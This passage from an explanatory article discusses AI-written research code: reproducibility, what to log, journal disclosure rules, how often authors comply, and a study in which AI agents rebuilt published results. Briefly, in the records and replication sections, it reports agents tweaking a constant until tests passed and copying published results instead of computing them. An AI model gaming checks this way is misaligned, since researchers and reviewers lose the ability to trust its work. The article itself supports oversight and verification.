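A researcher can ask a colleague how the analysis should handle patients who stopped taking their pills, but a reader of the published paper may not know that anyone had to decide. Readers and reviewers can catch what the author missed only if they have the code and data and take the time to check them. In the 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues, nearly 80% of scientists said they published research code at least sometimes, but only 9.5% said people outside their group reused it most of the time or always. People can read code without reusing it, but a lot of published code has probably never had a careful outside reader.

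### Rerunning the code and rerunning the prompt

Someone who wants to repeat an AI-written analysis can either run the saved code or give the AI the original prompt again. The saved code should give the same numbers if the data, the programming language version and the package versions are the same and the script sets a fixed random seed. The prompt may produce a different analysis, because a model's output varies from run to run. After a few years, it may be impossible to run the prompt on the original model, because companies retire old models.

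A successful rerun shows only that the code produces the published numbers. The script that counted every patient four times would give the same wrong result on any computer. A rerun is better at exposing missing files or a published table that came from an older version of the script.

### What to record

Ben Dichter argues in The Transmitter's *Should neuroscientists ‘vibe code’?* that laboratories should log their prompts, model versions and repeated attempts, including the failed ones. He also wants a named person to be able to defend every line of code to reviewers. The table lists what a full record would include.

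| Item | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Code, exactly as run | What did the analysis do to the data? |
| Data, or instructions for getting them | Does the code give the published numbers? |
| Environment (versions of the language and packages) | If the numbers differ, could a software update be the reason? |
| Model and version | If somebody finds a fault in this model, which papers might it affect? |
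| Prompts | Which choices did the researcher make, and which did the AI make? |
| Agent logs | What did the agent try, change or discard along the way? |
| Tests, and where the expected answers came from | What would have made the code fail? |

Code and data are the most useful items for finding mistakes. With them, a reviewer could find the duplicated patients without knowing which model wrote the script.

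The logs matter most when the final code doesn't show how the researcher arrived at it. They could show that an agent had adjusted a constant until the tests passed, or that the researcher had run the agent 20 times and published the result they liked best. But a researcher could hide the other 19 runs by leaving them out of the record.

*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes open-source projects that ask contributors to label each change with a short line such as "Assisted-By". One project has three categories, for code that is fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated or mostly human-written. A laboratory could label its scripts the same way, which would help a reviewer decide which scripts to check first.

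### What journals require

Elsevier has different rules for AI-written prose and AI-written code. Under its *Generative AI policies for journals*, authors declare AI help with the manuscript in a separate statement but describe AI-written code in detail in the Methods section. The code must meet the same standards of validity and reproducibility as any other. Zhang (2026) announced the revised rules in August in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, and writes there that authors should describe AI use in the research itself "in a reproducible way". Authors can best meet this requirement by sharing the code as well as the prompt.

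Elsevier also advises authors to keep their prompts, the tool's logs and evidence of how they reviewed the output, and to supply these if an editor asks. This advice is about preparing manuscripts, but it would be at least as useful for analysis code.

Springer Nature sorts uses of AI by risk. Its August summary, *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), lists data cleaning, removing duplicates and polishing language as "green", or low risk. Recommending a statistical test is "amber", which requires human oversight, verification and disclosure. The summary does not mention writing code. Rating data cleaning as low risk seems wrong, because a mistake there can change a result without any visible sign, as the blood pressures of 999 did.

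According to Manusights' *Science Advances AI Policy*, a summary on a commercial site, the *Science* journals want authors to describe in the Methods section any AI edit that changes what the code does, and to give the model's name and version.

The Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS) reviews research software itself. It requires every paper to have a section on AI use, even if the authors used none. Those who did must name the tools and versions, say where they used them and for what, and confirm that people reviewed and validated all AI-generated content and made the main design decisions. If a disclosure is incomplete or inaccurate, the journal may reject the paper without review or inform the authors' institution.

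Smith (2026), in *Preparing JOSS for a generative AI future*, explains that JOSS used to require about three months of a developer's work, which an AI can now sometimes do in hours. The journal now looks for evidence such as thorough tests and explanations of design choices. Software developed in private needs at least six months of public history before submission. But JOSS excludes short-lived code written for a single use, so these rules don't apply to most analysis scripts.

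Guidance from the UK's Software Sustainability Institute applies to any research code. In *Responsible use of AI in research software*, Edmunds advises researchers to disclose AI use in the project's README (its introductory file), at the top of the relevant code files and in the paper, and to explain what human review the code received. The explanation of the review is the most useful part, because "we reviewed the code" could mean anything from a glance to a full set of known-answer tests. Edmunds also suggests that researchers who doubt the code's reliability might keep it for personal projects. But if a published result depends on the code, keeping it private would make any mistakes harder to find.

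Computer science conferences often give authors less guidance. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found that 35 of 65 leading conferences had a disclosure policy. The field's four main societies also had policies, but none of the four specified what details a disclosure statement should contain.

### How often authors comply

Few authors disclose AI help with their prose. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu found that 76 of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 disclosed using AI writing tools, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed*. One in 40 papers with statistical signs of AI-written text disclosed it. No comparable method can estimate how many papers used AI-written code, because the code often isn't in the paper.

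Disclosure is more common at computer science conferences. Mohapatra and Pruthi used an AI model to find and classify disclosure statements in papers from two of them. At ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, 64% of submissions had a statement, and 16% of those statements mentioned writing or editing code. At EMNLP 2025, a language technology conference, 40% of accepted papers had a statement, and 23% of those statements mentioned code. So only about a tenth of the papers at either conference disclosed AI help with code, although nearly everyone in the field programs.

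ICLR made the section mandatory for 2027. For *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) read the statements in 160 of the new submissions, and none said that the work was done without AI. The authors reported help only with writing and similar tasks in 61 papers, help with code at most in 37, help with ideas or analysis in 37, and an AI doing research work largely on its own in 24. Requiring the section therefore seems to get authors to disclose more, though AI use also grew between the two years.

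Disclosure is rarer in the records of scientific software. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) examined 11 quantum-computing projects and eight other scientific projects written in Python. The median quantum project had AI use disclosed in 0.43% of the year's proposed changes, compared with 4.56% for the median project in the other group. All eight of the other projects ask contributors to disclose AI use, but only three of the quantum projects do.

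In a typical statement about code, Mohapatra and Pruthi write in their own paper that they "used generative AI tools (Claude Code) to create and edit software code", specifically to make the program that extracted disclosure statements run in parallel. They add that all "generated code was manually verified for correctness", list tasks for which they did not use AI, and take responsibility for the paper. This is more specific than most statements because it identifies which part of the code to examine, but it gives neither the model's version nor the method of verification. A reviewer would learn much more from a sentence such as "we ran the old and new versions on 100 papers and got identical output".

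### Rebuilding results without the original code

A reviewer can also test an analysis by rewriting its code from the paper's description. This used to take too long to do routinely. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do it for 48 economics and political science papers. People had already confirmed that the original code for these papers reproduced the published results.

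The researchers first used an AI to extract each paper's methods and blank out the numbers in its tables. The agents received the methods, the empty tables and the original data, but not the paper or its code. The researchers hid the results because agents in an early version of the system had often copied them. The agents wrote new code to fill in the tables, and an ordinary program compared their results with the published ones.

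They tested seven combinations of AI model and agent program. The best, GPT-5.4 in a program called OpenCode, matched the sign of 91% of the regression coefficients it produced, and the worst matched 75%. Guessing "positive" every time would have matched 68%. More than 80% of the best agent's coefficients were within roughly the published margin of error (1.96 of the original standard errors). These figures leave out coefficients an agent failed to produce, 14% of the total for the best agent.

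Whole papers were harder to reproduce. The researchers graded each number by how far it was from the original, with an A for up to 2% and a B for up to 20%, and averaged the grades for each paper. The best agent averaged an A or B on about 63% of papers.

Kohler and colleagues then had an AI trace the discrepancies to their causes. It most often attributed them to the paper omitting or misdescribing something the original code did, and next most often to the agent. In one case, the paper left out which number in the data stood for the Democratic Party, and one agent guessed 100 while another correctly guessed 200. People who checked a sample agreed that 49 of 53 discrepancies were meaningful but confirmed only 33 of 49 causes, so the ranking of causes is uncertain.

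Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes of their own, but they would still have to guess what a paper leaves out. These gaps may become more common if an AI writes the analysis, because authors can't report choices it made without their noticing.

### Could journals check every submission?

Phelan (2026), in *First Editorial of 2026*, reports that *Science* has worked with a company called DataSeer to automatically check whether authors follow the journal's rule on sharing data and code. A journal could go further and have an AI agent run the authors' code, then rebuild the main results without using that code.

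The check would cost little. In an April version of their paper, Kohler and colleagues reported average costs of $0.93 to $7.54 per paper and average times of 8 to 35 minutes. At the highest average cost, checking 1,000 submissions three times each would cost about $23,000. Repeating the check would be sensible because when Kohler and colleagues ran the same agent again, 25% to 32% of the coefficients they compared differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error.

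Rebuilding the patient study's analysis would have an advantage over rerunning it, because an agent told to compare 100 treated with 100 untreated patients would probably count each patient once. Unless the agent made the same join as the original analysis, the journal would notice the difference if it compared standard errors or row counts as well as the estimated effects.

False alarms are a bigger problem. All 48 papers had working code, yet a journal that flagged every paper graded below B would have flagged at least 37% of them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submissions contain a serious coding error and the check flags them all. At that rate, it would also flag about 333 of the other 900, so fewer than one flag in four would point to a serious error. Many of the other flags would still reveal an incomplete methods section, which the authors could correct. Journals should therefore ask authors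 to explain a mismatch rather than reject the paper because of it. Authors could also run the check themselves before submitting.

Nobody knows how many real errors this check would catch, because Kohler and colleagues chose papers whose code had already passed an earlier check, and planted no errors in them. Researchers could measure this by adding known faults, such as duplicated rows, to some of the original scripts. The check also needs data, which some authors cannot share, and a secure system, because publishers don't allow reviewers to put manuscripts into public AI tools.

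### Objections to disclosure

One objection is that disclosure becomes a formality. *AI Disclosure Without Accountability* (2026), based on a review of 80 articles, argues that current rules produce symbolic transparency that nobody can verify. Mohapatra and Pruthi found good evidence of this. Their study identified 95 ICLR submissions with an identical three-paragraph statement, and overlapping authorship did not account for the repetition. The statement said that AI had played no part in the research methods, which may not have been true of all 95.

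Journals can reduce this problem by asking authors for evidence that reviewers can check, such as a test they can run, instead of a statement that the authors "thoroughly reviewed" their code, which nobody can verify. Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a standard form that lists specific tasks and asks how the authors checked the AI's work. Authors could fill in the form carelessly too, but a false answer to a specific question is easier to expose than a vague assurance.

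Logs can be useful to a reviewer even when they are too long to read in full. Kohler and colleagues' agents processed an average of 2.3 to 5.6 million tokens (pieces of words) per paper, depending on the agent. Much of this was probably the same material processed repeatedly, but even a fraction of it would be more than a reviewer could read. Someone who doubts one number can still search the log for it, and an AI can look for suspicious changes. In the Carnegie Mellon audit, an AI reviewer detected problems much better with the code and logs than with the paper alone, though it also raised false alarms. It seems reasonable for authors to keep the logs and supply them on request, after removing any confidential data.

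The most serious objection to disclosure is that reviewers may penalize honest authors for it. Leysen and colleagues tested this with six AI reviewers by changing only the AI-use statement in 150 ICLR submissions. Four of the reviewers saw a version in which AI had written code that the authors then reviewed and ran. None of the four rated it significantly differently from a version with no AI use, and the average differences were below 0.1 on a ten-point scale. But when the statement said that an agent had planned and run the experiments, three of the six reviewers gave significantly lower ratings. In simulations with these three, the statement led to the rejection of an extra 8% to 18% of papers that would otherwise have been accepted.

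These were AI reviewers judging one wording of each statement, and Leysen and colleagues know of no similar study of human reviewers. They suggest that journals could collect the statements without showing them to an AI reviewer. Disclosure can also make human reviewers less careful. rOpenSci, which reviews scientific software, warns in *Software Review in the Era of AI* (2026) that a reviewer may completely ignore tests that authors declare to be AI-generated. Those tests may need the closest reading, because they can repeat the code's mistakes. A journal could address both problems by giving the statement to whoever checks the code but not to those who rate the paper.
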